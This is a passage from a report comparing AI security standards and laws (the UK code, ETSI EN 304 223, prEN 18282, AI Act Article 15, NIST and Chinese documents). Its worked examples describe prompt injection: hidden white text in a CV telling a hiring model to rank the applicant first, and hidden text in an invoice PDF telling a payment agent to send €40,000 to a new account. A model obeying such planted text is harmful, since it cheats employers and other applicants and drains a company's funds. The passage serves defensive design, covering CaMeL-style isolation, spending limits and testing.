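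- Developers must put every system through a security assessment before release. Using independent security testers is only a recommendation, so a company can test its own product and conform.

The history of the testing provisions partly explains this. The draft recommended red teaming, in which testers attack a system as an adversary would, and an independent external evaluation where possible. Some respondents found these provisions too prescriptive and pointed out that there was no agreed international framework for red teaming. DSIT agreed and cut the provisions back. The text still recommends independent testers, with a "should", but omits the word "external" and no longer mentions red teaming.

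Two more expectations disappeared without any softening of verbs. The Guidelines follow a "secure by default" approach, but none of the 72 provisions mentions default settings, and neither did those in the May 2024 draft. The draft did require effective safeguards around a model's outputs "through non-AI components and processes", meaning conventional code or trained people that can stop those outputs from causing damage. DSIT replaced this with a recommendation to enable human oversight. Conventional code around the model is among the most important defences against prompt injection, so this looks like the most serious loss in the consultation. Provision 5.1.2-6 partly makes up for it by requiring developers and operators to give an AI system only the permissions on other systems that its function needs.

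### Four steps from expectation to requirement

The changes between these texts suggest a method that works for other norms too. It has four steps.

1. *Name who must act.* "The supply chain should be secure" puts no one under a duty. A requirement needs a role that an assessor can match to a particular company or department.
2. *Name the object.* This is the file, permission, log or document that the duty is about. If the object is "the system", two assessors may inspect different things.
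3. *Fix the verb.* This means choosing between "shall" and "should", and also choosing the action. The draft code required developers and operators to "adopt" appropriate access controls. The standard requires them to evaluate their access controls and "identify appropriate measures", which a company could literally satisfy with a memo.
4. *Name the evidence.* Someone who was not there when the work was done must be able to look at something and decide whether the requirement is met.

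The supply chain norm, UN norm (i), is a good test case because it starts from nothing more definite than "reasonable steps". At the far end is provision 5.2.4-1.2 of the standard, under which developers "shall release cryptographic hashes for model components that are made available to other stakeholders". A hash is a short fingerprint that a program computes from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file. The four steps look like this in the successive texts:

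| Text | Who | Object | Verb | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN norm (i), 2015 | States | Integrity of the supply chain | Should take reasonable steps | None named |
| Guidelines, 2023 | "You", the provider | Model files and datasets | Compute and share (a description, without "shall") | Hashes and/or signatures, as soon as the model is trained |
| Draft UK code, 2024 | Developers | Documentation of the model | Should include | Hashes or signatures listed in the documentation |
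| Final UK code and EN 304 223, 2025 | Developers | Model components made available to others | Shall release | The released hashes |

The role of developer includes a start-up that fine-tunes someone else's model. But according to the UK code, a company that only sells or offers models, and neither develops nor deploys them, is probably outside the code's scope. ETSI kept the definitions of the roles but not this explanation. A website that distributes other people's model files therefore does not seem to be required to give visitors its own hashes, although an attacker might well choose to swap a file there.

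The provision's object, "model components", is narrow enough for an assessor to list. The Guidelines also covered datasets and checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), and called for hashes as soon as training ended. The provision applies only when a component goes to someone else. It would not reveal that an employee had altered the weights before release, because the developer would compute the hash from the altered file.

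DSIT changed the verb from "should" to "shall" after respondents asked for it. It also changed the action from listing hashes in a document to releasing them. This second change brought the text back to the aim of the Guidelines, since a customer can't use a hash in an internal document.

The provision doesn't set out a test, and ETSI leaves guidance on assessment to a companion document, TS 104 216, but a test is easy to design. The assessor asks the developer for a list of every component it has supplied to others, with each component's hash and the place where the hash was published. She then gets a copy of one component from a customer rather than the developer, computes its hash and compares it with the published one. If a component has no published hash, the developer has failed the provision. If the hashes differ, the file has changed somewhere between the developer and the customer,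 and someone has to find out whether the cause was an attack or an unrecorded update.

This requirement is much easier to check than "reasonable steps". A competent assessor could finish the check in an afternoon, and two assessors would almost certainly reach the same answer.

This requirement leaves out much of the norm, though. Under norm (i), states should also try to prevent harmful hidden functions. If a backdoor was already in the model when the developer computed the hash, the hash is still valid. Other provisions have to deal with that threat, chiefly those on training data and on re-running evaluations before using a released model.

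The word "signatures" appears in the draft code but not in the final one, and the government response doesn't give a reason. According to the standard, hashes let others verify the authenticity of a component. This is true only if they get the hash through a channel the attacker doesn't control, because someone who can replace a model on a download page can usually replace the hash next to it. A digital signature would make that harder. An assessor should therefore also check where the developer publishes its hashes, although this check isn't part of the provision.

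No provision plainly requires a customer to compare the hashes either. The closest is 5.2.1-2, which requires developers, operators and data custodians to have processes and tools to authenticate their assets. An assessor can reasonably read this to include checking a hash that a supplier has published, but an operator could dispute that reading.

### What the standard's references prove

At the start of most principles, ETSI lists related documents. The 2023 Guidelines appear under seven of the 13 principles and the G7's Hiroshima code under five. For the Guidelines, these listings reflect engineering requirements that came from international commitments. DSIT states that it based its code on the Guidelines, and the shared headings support this.

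The citations are weaker evidence. DSIT commissioned a literature review, which found 45 distinct recommendations in 67 sources, and used it to indicate where publications overlap with the principles. A citation therefore means that two texts overlap in content, not that one came from the other. Principles 1 and 12 don't cite the Guidelines, although their titles derive from headings in the Guidelines. Citations of the Hiroshima code show that its security action and the standard share some subjects, such as risk assessment, protection of assets and monitoring, but they can't show that any provision exists because of the G7's leaders.

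The status of these references also changed. In April 2025, ETSI listed 21 documents as normative, meaning necessary for applying the specification. They included the Guidelines, the Hiroshima code, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and a software toolkit from Nvidia. An assessor would have found it very hard to decide whether a company had applied all 21. EN 304 223 has no normative references and lists the documents as informative, so a company can conform without reading any of them. This makes conformity easier to test, but it also means that nobody can use the standard to hold a company to the Hiroshima code.

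No UN document is among the 25 references. An annex to DSIT's call for views describes British work on AI in the Security Council, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union, but doesn't mention the eleven norms or the working group that was then discussing them. DSIT expected its own research and code to inform multilateral discussions. The UN's latest text, A/80/257, includes sentences on AI systems and security by design, but it can't have influenced the provisions, which had been in their present form for more than five months when delegations adopted it in July 2025.

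It would therefore be wrong to say that EN 304 223 was written to implement the UN norms. The norms may have influenced it indirectly, since the agencies behind the Guidelines belong to governments that had accepted the norms years before, but there is no document to prove this. Whether the standard helps to fulfil the norms is a separate question that depends on its content. The 2021 guidance suggests common rules and standards for supply chain security. A government that promotes EN 304 223 among its suppliers is doing something of this kind and could report it to the Global Mechanism as a step under norm (i).

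### "Proportionate", "appropriate" and the missing numbers

Some of the provisions are hard to test because their qualifiers are vague. Developers must take "proportionate" measures to protect weights and training data that might be confidential, organisations must review their security training "regularly", and updates are due "where possible". A sceptic could say that the standard just repeats the norm's vagueness in numbered provisions.

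The sceptic is right about some provisions. Provision 5.2.1-4.2, on confidential weights, passes the first three steps because it has an actor, an object and a "shall". It fails the fourth because a developer who protects its weights with a shared password and one who keeps them on isolated machines can both call their protection proportionate. Even the Hiroshima code is more specific, since it mentions limited access, physical security and insiders. ETSI cites the code under this principle but didn't adopt that detail.

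The usual argument for leaving fixed thresholds out of a standard is that they become outdated. Bygrave made the same point about statutes, and it is convincing for technical values. Provision 5.2.2-2 gives limits on how fast customers can query a model as an example of a defence against attackers who want to copy or poison it. Any figure in the text would have depended on the model and the attack, and attackers would have adapted to it long before ETSI could revise the standard.

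But DSIT also removed numbers that new attacks would not make obsolete. The draft required organisations to review their AI security training at least every six months. DSIT took out all such periods so that the provisions would not be "overly prescriptive". At worst, a new attack would make a review interval too long, and the provision could still have required an earlier review when a new threat appeared. With the six-month interval, an assessor could have asked for two dated records a year. The provision now says "regularly", and a company that last updated its course three years ago can dispute what that means.

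The drafters sometimes dropped a strict-sounding requirement because nobody could have shown that they met it. The draft obliged developers and data controllers to validate that public training data would not compromise their security. This is close to impossible for a dataset collected from millions of web pages, and according to the final text, developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. Provision 5.2.4-2 instead requires developers to document where public data came from, how they obtained it and how the model uses it. A further recommendation is to record the address of each page and the time of collection. If someone later reports that a page was poisoned, the developer can look up whether it was in the training set. The new provision gives much less assurance about security, but an assessor can check compliance by choosing a few documents from the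 dataset and asking for their records.

For the adjectives that remain, the best remedy is for the developer to write down its own threshold before the assessment. For 5.2.1-4.2, a page or two could be enough to state who might want to steal the weights, what they could do, which protections the developer has chosen, and what test result would show that those protections are too weak. An assessor can then check whether the document was written before the release, whether it leaves out an obvious attacker, and whether the real system matches it. This fits Bygrave's reading of security by design as a duty of best reasonable effort, because it gives the assessor a record of the effort.

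This remedy lets a careless company set itself a low threshold and meet it. The company could partly justify doing so by citing provision 5.1.3-1.3 of the standard, which lets system operators choose controls based on cost and their "corporate risk tolerance". Patients or account holders who bear the consequences of an attack may tolerate less risk than the operator does. Customers with enough bargaining power can require stricter thresholds in their contracts, which they renew more often than ETSI revises a standard. For example, a hospital that buys a diagnostic model could require a review of staff training every six months, signed model files, and an independent security test before each major update.

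## Choosing which standards to build to

A chatbot developer who wants to follow a standard has to choose among EN 304 223, two international standards, three American documents, a family of Chinese standards and a European draft written for the AI Act, all of which could apply to the same product. Their engineering content overlaps a good deal. They differ more in what a regulator or customer has to accept as proof, which depends on the law around each document.

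### The duty in Article 15

According to a European Ombudsman document on the AI Act's standards, EU legislators have since 1985 limited product laws to "essential requirements" and left the technical details to harmonised standards.

Article 15 of the AI Act, reproduced in full on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, sets the essential security requirement for high-risk AI systems. These systems must resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting vulnerabilities. Where appropriate, the safeguards must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with pre-trained components), inputs designed to cause mistakes, attacks on confidentiality, and model flaws.

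By the four steps of the previous section, the cybersecurity provision in Article 15 is only half a requirement. It has an object and a "shall", and the Act puts the duty on the provider, usually the developer. But the solutions need only be "appropriate to the relevant circumstances and the risks", and the article doesn't specify what evidence would show this. The article is also less concrete about security than about accuracy. Providers must declare accuracy levels in the instructions for use, and the Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy and robustness. There are no equivalent provisions for cybersecurity, so a buyer can look up a system's accuracy but not how often attacks on it succeed. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) also finds legal shortcomings in Article 15.

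### From the duty to a presumption

The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards sets out how a standard acquires legal effect:

1. The Commission sends a standardisation request to one or more of the three European standards bodies: CEN, CENELEC (its counterpart for electrical technology) and ETSI. For the AI Act, it asked CEN and CENELEC to cover ten areas, including cybersecurity.
2. Experts draft the text in JTC 21, a joint committee that CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft.
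3. National standards bodies comment and vote on the draft in an "enquiry". Normally they vote once more before publication.
4. The Commission checks the published standard against the Act. If the standard reflects the law accurately, the Commission has the EU's Official Journal cite it, with an annex that maps its clauses to the Act's articles.
5. From then on, authorities presume that a system that complies with the standard meets the requirements it covers.

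If a provider follows a cited standard, the presumption puts the burden of proof on an authority to show that the system falls short. A provider that chooses its own methods must justify them. An authority can still rebut the presumption, which applies only to what the standard covers.

Harmonised standards also save some manufacturers the cost of an outside assessor, because certain product laws let a company assess its own product if it has followed them. When the product is also a high-risk AI system, the company keeps this option only if it has applied harmonised standards, or the Commission's specifications, for all of the AI Act's requirements for such systems. Without a cybersecurity standard, the company could therefore need a third-party assessment.

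Common specifications are the Commission's fallback. Under the European Commission's *Article 41*, the Commission may write them if the standards bodies decline its request, miss the deadline, depart from what it asked for, or pay too little attention to fundamental rights. It must also be the case that no harmonised standard covering the requirements is cited in the Official Journal or expected to be within a reasonable period. Common specifications carry the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but put more pressure on providers that don't follow them, which must justify that their own solution is at least equivalent.

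### Where the European standards stand

The standard meant for Article 15 is CEN and CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the draft prEN 18282. It went to enquiry in May 2026, and the German enquiry closes on 15 July, according to *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the catalogue entry from the German standards institute, DIN. As a draft, it confers no presumption of conformity, and its cover states that it may not be called a European Standard.

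Developers can still learn a lot from it. Its chapter on measures covers data poisoning, model poisoning, evasion, confidentiality attacks and model flaws, with the article's five verbs as sub-headings for each. Before applying the measures, the provider identifies vulnerabilities, threats and risks. Afterwards, it tests the system and documents the results. The tests include red teaming, which the British government cut from its code. Threats to generative AI models get about a page with no such breakdown, which is little given how many new products run on these models. If a technique is not reasonably attainable, the provider may substitute another and justify the choice in its technical documentation.

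The draft also leaves out conventional cybersecurity. A provider could follow every clause and still run its model on an unpatched server, which is the kind of gap Lai and Spring warn about. Article 15 does not exclude conventional cybersecurity, so the provider will need other evidence that its server is secure.

EN 304 223 covers more of that ground and is finished, but it almost certainly carries no presumption of conformity under the AI Act. The Commission addressed its request to CEN and CENELEC, and in May 2025 the chair of ETSI's AI security committee noted in *A view from ETSI TC SAI* (Cadzow, 2025) that ETSI had not been invited to respond. The standard lists the Act only as an informative reference and has no annex mapping its provisions to the Act. Cadzow pointed out that ETSI had mapped the earlier version, TS 104 223, to the Act in a separate report and found that it matched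 most of the requirements. A provider would therefore still have to make its own argument for compliance, but EN 304 223 would be useful in preparing it.

### The Omnibus dates

The high-risk rules were due to apply before the standards were ready. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the European Commission's research service, the Joint Research Centre, gave providers' deadlines as two or three years after August 2024. The European Union postponed these dates in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus, which entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the first deadline. Its preamble lists late standards, missing guidance and governments' delays in setting up national authorities as reasons for the change.

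- For systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026.
- For AI in products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices, they apply from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

Both dates are fixed. If the cybersecurity standard is late again, Article 15 will apply without it.

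Systems already on the market get a further exemption. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2 August 2030. The exemption spares companies from recertifying old products, but a provider that redesigns its system to fix a serious security weakness could become subject to all the high-risk duties, which it would avoid by leaving the design alone. How often this happens will depend on which changes authorities regard as "significant".

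The Omnibus could also narrow Article 15 for some products. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where product-safety laws already protect people at least as well as the AI Act, and it may limit the Act's requirements there, including those on cybersecurity. It must also ask the standards bodies for documents that help companies comply with both the AI Act and product-safety laws.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

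The Cyber Resilience Act covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that connects to a device or network, whether or not it contains AI. Medical devices and vehicles have their own rules. A service that customers reach only through a browser is generally outside the Act, unless it does remote processing that a covered product needs to work. One part of the essential requirements covers the product's properties, including the secure default configuration that Ruohonen mentions, and another covers how the manufacturer handles vulnerabilities. Most of the requirements apply from 11 December 2027, although the reporting duties started in September 2026. The Commission has requested separate harmonised standards for this Act from ETSI as well as CEN and CENELEC.

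A high-risk AI system can fall under both the AI Act and the Cyber Resilience Act. If it meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act, it also counts as meeting Article 15 of the AI Act. This rule was already in the Cyber Resilience Act, and the Omnibus copies it into the AI Act. It applies only to the extent that the manufacturer's EU declaration of conformity covers the requirements of Article 15, so a declaration that covers passwords and updates but omits data poisoning would not be enough.

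### NIST, ISO/IEC and China

No American document works like a harmonised standard. NIST writes voluntary guidance, which becomes binding when a contract or rule refers to it. Three of its documents concern AI security.

The secure development profile for generative AI, SP 800-218A, extends the Secure Software Development Framework to AI models. For example, it adds a practice of checking the integrity of training data before use. NIST wrote it under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, but developers can still follow it. The Cyber AI Profile applies NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and resisting attackers who use AI. Only the first of these is AI security in the sense used here.

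The control overlays are closer to engineering. They adapt SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls, to particular uses, such as fine-tuning a predictive model or running a single agent. NIST also publishes procedures for checking the catalogue's controls, such as access logging. Federal agencies must follow SP 800-53, and the overlays could reach the agencies' suppliers through contracts.

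A 2018 Ohio law works a little like the EU's presumption of conformity. It gives a company that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework, such as NIST's, a defence against certain lawsuits after a data breach. The company has to prove that it followed the framework, whereas in the EU an authority has to disprove conformity.

ISO/IEC 42001, from the two main international standards organisations, describes how an organisation should manage its AI work. An auditor can certify a company against it, but the certificate covers processes and doesn't show that a model withstands an attack. The AI Act separately requires a quality management system. The European Commission found the goals and definitions of ISO/IEC 42001 out of line with the Act and asked for a new European standard instead. ISO/IEC 27090 deals with attacks on AI systems, but it is guidance, so companies can't be certified against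 it. The draft European standard prEN 18282 takes its definition of data poisoning from the ISO/IEC 27090 draft with small changes, which is one way international work reaches European law.

In China, the letters GB/T mark a national standard as recommended. GB/T 45654-2025 sets basic security requirements for generative AI services, and companion standards cover training data and data labelling. Ignoring GB/T 45654-2025 would still be unwise, because binding rules from 2023 require providers to pass a security assessment and register with the authorities if their services are offered to the public and could influence opinion, and the standard describes what such an assessment covers. Chinese has one word for safety and security, and the standard's requirements extend to what a model may say, including on politics. A good result is therefore weaker evidence of resistance to attackers than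 a foreign customer might infer from the English title. The AI Safety Governance Framework, whose second version appeared in September 2025, classifies risks and countermeasures at a more general level and is not binding.

| Document | Subject | Status | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18282 | AI-specific security of high-risk systems | Draft, at enquiry from May 2026 | None yet; presumption if the Official Journal cites the final text |
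| EN 304 223 | Baseline security of AI over the life cycle | Adopted December 2025 | Voluntary |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Secure development of generative AI | Final, July 2024 | Voluntary, or by contract |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile | AI within a general security programme | Preliminary draft, December 2025 | Voluntary |
| NIST control overlays | Controls for particular uses of AI | Concept paper, August 2025; overlays to follow in stages | Voluntary for companies |
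| ISO/IEC 42001 | Managing AI in an organisation | Published 2023 | Voluntary, certifiable |
| ISO/IEC 27090 | Guidance on attacks against AI | Still a draft in May 2026 | Voluntary |
| GB/T 45654-2025 | Security of generative AI services | In effect since November 2025 | Recommended, but relevant to a mandatory assessment |
| China's governance framework | Risks and countermeasures | Version 2.0, September 2025 | Non-binding |

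### Who gets to write them

The main reasons for leaving this work to standards bodies are practical. A ministry rarely employs people who have defended a model against poisoning, while standards committees can recruit them from companies and universities. Countries can also share standards more easily than laws. For example, CEN can adopt an ISO standard outright, so a company does not have to run two versions of the same test.

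Even supporters accept that the standards process is slow. Almost five years passed between the founding of JTC 21 and the enquiry on its cybersecurity draft, and legislators eventually changed the law to accommodate the standards. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced that if the enquiry on an AI standard is positive, they will skip the second vote and publish, leaving any comments for the next edition. They called the measure exceptional and temporary, and stressed that the enquiry remains open to all national members and stakeholders.

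Accepting an imperfect security standard to meet the deadline seems reasonable, because attacks change quickly and companies can do more with an imperfect text in 2026 than with a better one after the deadline. But a large company with an engineer in the working group can influence the draft before the enquiry begins, while a charity that first sees the text during the enquiry may have to wait until the second edition for even a good objection to be addressed.

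This adds to an older worry that industry has too much influence over standards. Experts join through their national standards bodies, and their time is usually paid for by an employer with an interest in the result. EU law gives consumer groups and trade unions a place in the process, but only the national bodies vote. The Commission also funds participation through programmes such as StandICT.eu, which has paid over €7 million to more than 900 experts across all of information technology. That is roughly €8,000 each, enough for a few weeks of an engineer's work on a text that takes years to write.

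DIN charges at least €149.80 for the English version of the draft standard prEN 18282, whereas ETSI lets anyone download EN 304 223 for free. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the public interest required access to several harmonised standards on toy safety, because such standards form part of EU law. The same reasoning should apply to standards for hiring systems.

Poorer countries have even less say. The members of CEN and CENELEC come from 34 countries, all in Europe or on its edge. Seven of these countries, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye, are outside the EU but still vote on standards for an EU law. Kenya and Brazil have no vote, though their companies must comply with the same law if they sell in Europe. They can take part in ISO and IEC through their national bodies, but they need specialists to send.

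How much wider representation matters depends on the clause. It would hardly change the method for computing a hash. But prEN 18282 also has a clause on accepting risk, and deciding how much risk to leave with job applicants or patients is not a technical matter. People who bear such risks have a strong claim to help write that clause. Article 41 lets the Commission step in over fundamental rights, but only after the ordinary process has failed.

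### A hiring tool sold in the EU and the United States

Suppose a Canadian company sells employers in Germany and New York an online service that uses a language model to rank job applications. One applicant has added a line to her CV, in white text on a white background, telling the model to rank her first.

The AI Act applies to the company wherever it is based because, as the law firm Cooley explains, the Act covers providers worldwide that place AI on the EU market. Hiring is listed as a high-risk use, and the National Law Review confirms that the new date of 2 December 2027 covers employment. The company will need an authorised representative in the EU, but it can assess its own system. It is debatable whether an applicant is an "unauthorised third party" under Article 15, since she was invited to send a CV but not to give the model instructions. A careful company would assume that she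 is one.

| Document | For sales in the EU | For sales in the US | Evidence it can share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Binds from 2 December 2027 | No force | Threat model, CV test, data records |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | Binds now, on applicants' data | No force for US applicants | Threat model, access logs |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Binds from 11 December 2027 if customers install an app or connector | No force | Threat model, CV test |
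| prEN 18282 | Helps prepare | Helps with test design | Threat model, CV test, data records |
| EN 304 223 | Helps | Helps | Threat model, CV test, data records, access logs |
| NIST SP 800-218A | Helps | Helps; binds if a contract requires it | Threat model, CV test, data records |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Helps win customers | Helps win customers | Threat model, as an example of the process at work |
| Federal consumer protection and state data-security laws | No force | Bind; "reasonable" security | Threat model, access logs |
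| New York City's law on hiring tools | No force | Binds employers, on bias | None of these |

The CV test shows how one test can serve several standards. The company takes several hundred CVs and makes two copies of each, one clean and one with a hidden instruction. It runs both copies through the system and records how far the ranking changes. Because the copies are otherwise identical, any consistent difference must come from the instruction. Before the test, the company writes down how much change it would accept and what it assumes the attacker knows about the system. prEN 18282 has clauses on both points. A report in this form would also serve for the security assessment that EN 304 223 requires before release, the testing practices in NIST's profile, and an American customer's questionnaire. If the company designs the test for the most demanding document, it doesn't have to repeat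 it for the others.

Some evidence of meeting one standard does not help show that a tool meets another. The bias audit under New York City's law compares how often a tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, so a tool could pass it and still follow every hidden instruction.

To check the company's choice of standards, a reviewer can ask for a list of the documents it follows, with the edition and status of each. A claim of compliance with prEN 18282 means little without a date, because CEN and CENELEC can change the draft without notice. If the company claims a presumption of conformity, the reviewer asks for the citation in the Official Journal and checks which requirements the citation covers. She then picks one requirement from Article 15, such as resistance to manipulated inputs, and follows it through the list to a test report for the product version now on sale. Finally,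 she asks what the company has used for server security, because prEN 18282 doesn't cover it.

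## Designing the system around its threats and permissions

Provision 5.1.2-2 of EN 304 223 requires developers and system operators to design AI systems "to withstand adversarial AI attacks, unexpected inputs and AI system failure". An assessor can't test this requirement on its own, because no system withstands every attack and the provision doesn't specify which attacks it covers. The surrounding provisions make the duty more concrete by requiring developers and operators to analyse the threats to their own system and give it only the permissions on other systems that its function requires. If they rely on a person to catch mistakes, they must also build and verify the technical means for that person to do so.

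A hypothetical building-materials wholesaler wants an AI agent to read its suppliers' e-mails and pay their invoices. It receives 600 invoices a month, worth €900,000 in total, and keeps about €800,000 in the account it pays from. In the first design, the developer gives the agent a login to the accounts mailbox, write access to the accounting system and the right to make payments. These permissions let the agent do the whole job without involving a person.

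### A threat model for an agent that pays invoices

The threat model starts with what the company could lose. Money is the obvious asset, but the suppliers' bank details matter almost as much, because anyone who changes them can redirect every later payment. The mailbox also holds prices and contracts that competitors would like to see, and the company needs intact logs to find out afterwards what happened.

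Several kinds of attacker could reach these assets:

- A stranger can e-mail the agent and may need nothing else.
- A thief who has broken into a supplier's mailbox can write from the right address, in the middle of a real conversation.
- A dishonest supplier is already in the company's records and can mix false invoices with real ones.
- An employee can ask the agent to do something that he has no right to do himself.
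- An outsider can compromise a tool that the agent relies on, such as the program that turns PDF files into text.

The standard is of limited help here. ETSI lists data poisoning, model inversion and membership inference (working out whether a particular record was in the training data) as examples of attacks that a threat model should address. For a company that buys its model ready-made, these are mostly the supplier's problem. The examples omit prompt injection, the attack most likely to empty the wholesaler's account, although the standard's introduction mentions it. A team that considers only these examples will mostly document threats to its supplier's system instead of its own.

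Next, the designer separates trusted from untrusted input according to who can write it, rather than where the company stores it. The wholesaler can trust purchase orders that its own staff wrote, the warehouse's record of deliveries, and the supplier register, as long as only a few named employees can change it. It can't trust anything in an e-mail, including the sender's name, the attachments and their file names. A notes field in the accounting system is also untrusted if clerks paste suppliers' messages into it. Whatever the model writes after reading an e-mail is untrusted too, since an attacker may have influenced it. This is easy to overlook because the output looks like the company's own data.

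### Why a filter can't hold the line

A filter that scans incoming e-mails for hidden instructions is the simplest defence, but *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, a post by David C of the NCSC, explains why it won't be enough. The post compares the problem to a "confused deputy", a privileged program that can be tricked into acting for someone who lacks its privileges. Engineers can usually fix a confused deputy in conventional software. Because language models don't keep instructions and data apart, the post calls them "inherently confusable" and advises designers to reduce the risk and impact of prompt injection instead of waiting for a complete fix. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* reports that David C expects three popular remedies to fail: detecting injections, training models to put instructions above data, and explaining to a model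 what data is.

Invoices are especially hard to filter because honest ones are full of instructions. A supplier and a thief would both write "Please pay by Friday to the account below." Telling them apart requires knowing whose account it is, which a filter can't determine from the text alone.

Filters that did well in their makers' own tests have failed when researchers attacked them harder. Failures now have worse consequences, too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* quotes Fogel, a researcher from the security project OWASP, as saying that an injection used to produce a bad answer but can now set off a chain of real actions.

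Filters are still useful. According to Digital Watch's *New NIST study reveals inherent weaknesses in AI defences*, NIST wants developers to make attacks harder and more expensive, but doesn't expect them to eliminate every vulnerability. A filter that stops nine in ten crude attacks is worth having, as long as nobody gives the agent extra permissions because of it.

### Keeping untrusted text from choosing actions

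A sturdier approach is to arrange the system so that a fooled model can't do much. In 2023, Willison proposed a pattern with two language models, one that plans and acts without seeing untrusted content and one that reads the content but can't act. Debenedetti and colleagues developed this in 2025 into a system called CaMeL, which also keeps track of where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026), a later extension, describes the design. Applied to the wholesaler, it would work like this:

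1. The planning model receives only the company's request, such as "pay today's invoices that match a purchase order". It writes a plan in a restricted form of the programming language Python.
2. An interpreter, which is conventional software, runs the plan. Only the interpreter can call tools.
3. When the plan needs a fact from an e-mail, the interpreter passes the e-mail to a second, "quarantined" model, which returns a value such as an invoice number.
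4. The interpreter stores that value with labels that record its sources and who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. The wholesaler's policy could be that account numbers must come from the supplier register.

Suppose a PDF contains a line in white text telling the reader to send €40,000 to a new account. The quarantined model may well follow that instruction. But the plan already exists and has no step for carrying out instructions found in PDFs, so the model can only return a wrong value. If that value is an account number, its label shows that it came from an e-mail, and the interpreter blocks the payment.

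The usual test for such defences is AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives agents office tasks and plants injections in the data their tools return. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all of these attacks with "comparable task performance". *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) is slightly less favourable, reporting a "comparatively modest utility cost". It also finds CaMeL much more secure than three simpler defences: withholding tools that a task doesn't need, marking untrusted text, and repeating the user's request after that text.

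A buyer can't tell from a benchmark average which tasks suffer, though. CaMeL suits tasks whose steps the planner can lay out in advance. An assistant told to "do whatever the supplier asks in this e-mail" has to let untrusted text choose its actions, which the design forbids.

The other limit is that labels don't show whether a value is correct. *CaMeLoT* acknowledges that an injection can still change a variable's value and relies on the labels to limit the damage. That works for the account number, which has a trusted source. The amount is harder because it has to come from the invoice. If a supplier bills €4,800 for goods worth €3,000, the label will correctly show that the figure came from the supplier, and the interpreter won't block the payment. A false invoice can deceive the agent even without an injection, just as it can deceive a clerk. The company has to compare the amount with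 a record the supplier can't write to, such as the company's own purchase order.

Two studies from the autumn of 2026 extend CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* applies it to systems in which several agents exchange messages. In its example, a database agent and the agent coordinating the work both receive injected text through their tools, and CaMeL treats the text as untrusted data in both cases. The paper also predicts that CaMeL will reduce usefulness less as models get better at planning and writing code. *CaMeLoT* adds a check of the plan before it runs, using temporal logic, a formal way of stating what must happen and in what order. The wholesaler could require that no invoice is paid before it is matched with a purchase order, or that every invoice eventually reaches either the bank or a human. The second rule matters because an attacker might want a rival's invoices to go unpaid.

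Because the wholesaler's plan is the same every day, a programmer can write it once as ordinary code and use a single model only to pick out the invoice number, supplier and amount. This leaves no planning model to attack. The system still pays the invoices, though some would say it is hardly an agent anymore.

### Permissions, spending limits and approval points

In the revised design, a small conventional program, the payment service, stands between the agent and the bank. The company settles the permissions as follows:

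- The agent can read the accounts mailbox but can't send or delete messages. It can read purchase orders and the supplier register but can't change them.
- To request a payment, the agent submits a supplier number, an invoice number and an amount. The payment service looks up the account number in the register.
- The service pays up to €5,000 automatically if the amount fits an open purchase order and the warehouse has recorded the delivery.
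- Bills without a purchase order, such as those from couriers, go through automatically up to €500 each and €2,000 a day in total.
- An employee approves everything else. Before anyone changes a supplier's bank details, a colleague who doesn't approve payments calls the supplier on the number already on file.
- The bank refuses to pay out more than €100,000 a day from the account.

Under Provision 5.1.3-1.2, developers must also manage the risks of functions the system doesn't need. If the agent came with an unneeded web browser, the wholesaler would remove it.

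In the first design, any of the attackers might have taken the whole €800,000, perhaps in one night. For the revised design, assume that every filter has failed and the model does whatever the attacker wants. Assume also that staff take two working days to notice wrong payments and a month to notice a false bank account, which they discover when the real supplier complains.

| What the attacker manages to do | What limits the loss | Worst loss |
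|---|---|---|
| Controls the agent, but has no account in the register | The service pays only registered accounts | Nothing reaches him; up to €4,000 goes to the wrong suppliers, who can return it |
| Controls the agent and is a registered supplier | The daily limit on bills without a purchase order | €4,000 |
| Persuades staff to register a false account for the largest supplier | Payments still have to match purchase orders | €60,000, a month of that supplier's invoices |
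| Breaks into the payment service | The bank's daily limit | €200,000 |

An attacker who works through the model alone can now cost the wholesaler €4,000 instead of €800,000. Larger losses depend on a deceived employee or an insecure server. Lai and Spring made a similar point about ordinary software weaknesses. The wholesaler should probably put its next spending into preventing those losses rather than into a better filter.

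The table covers only money. The agent can still read confidential prices, but because it can't send e-mail, an attacker who injects a request for a competitor's price list has no obvious way to receive it. The designer also has to check less obvious routes, such as a free-text field on a bank transfer.

### What the Five Eyes agencies advise

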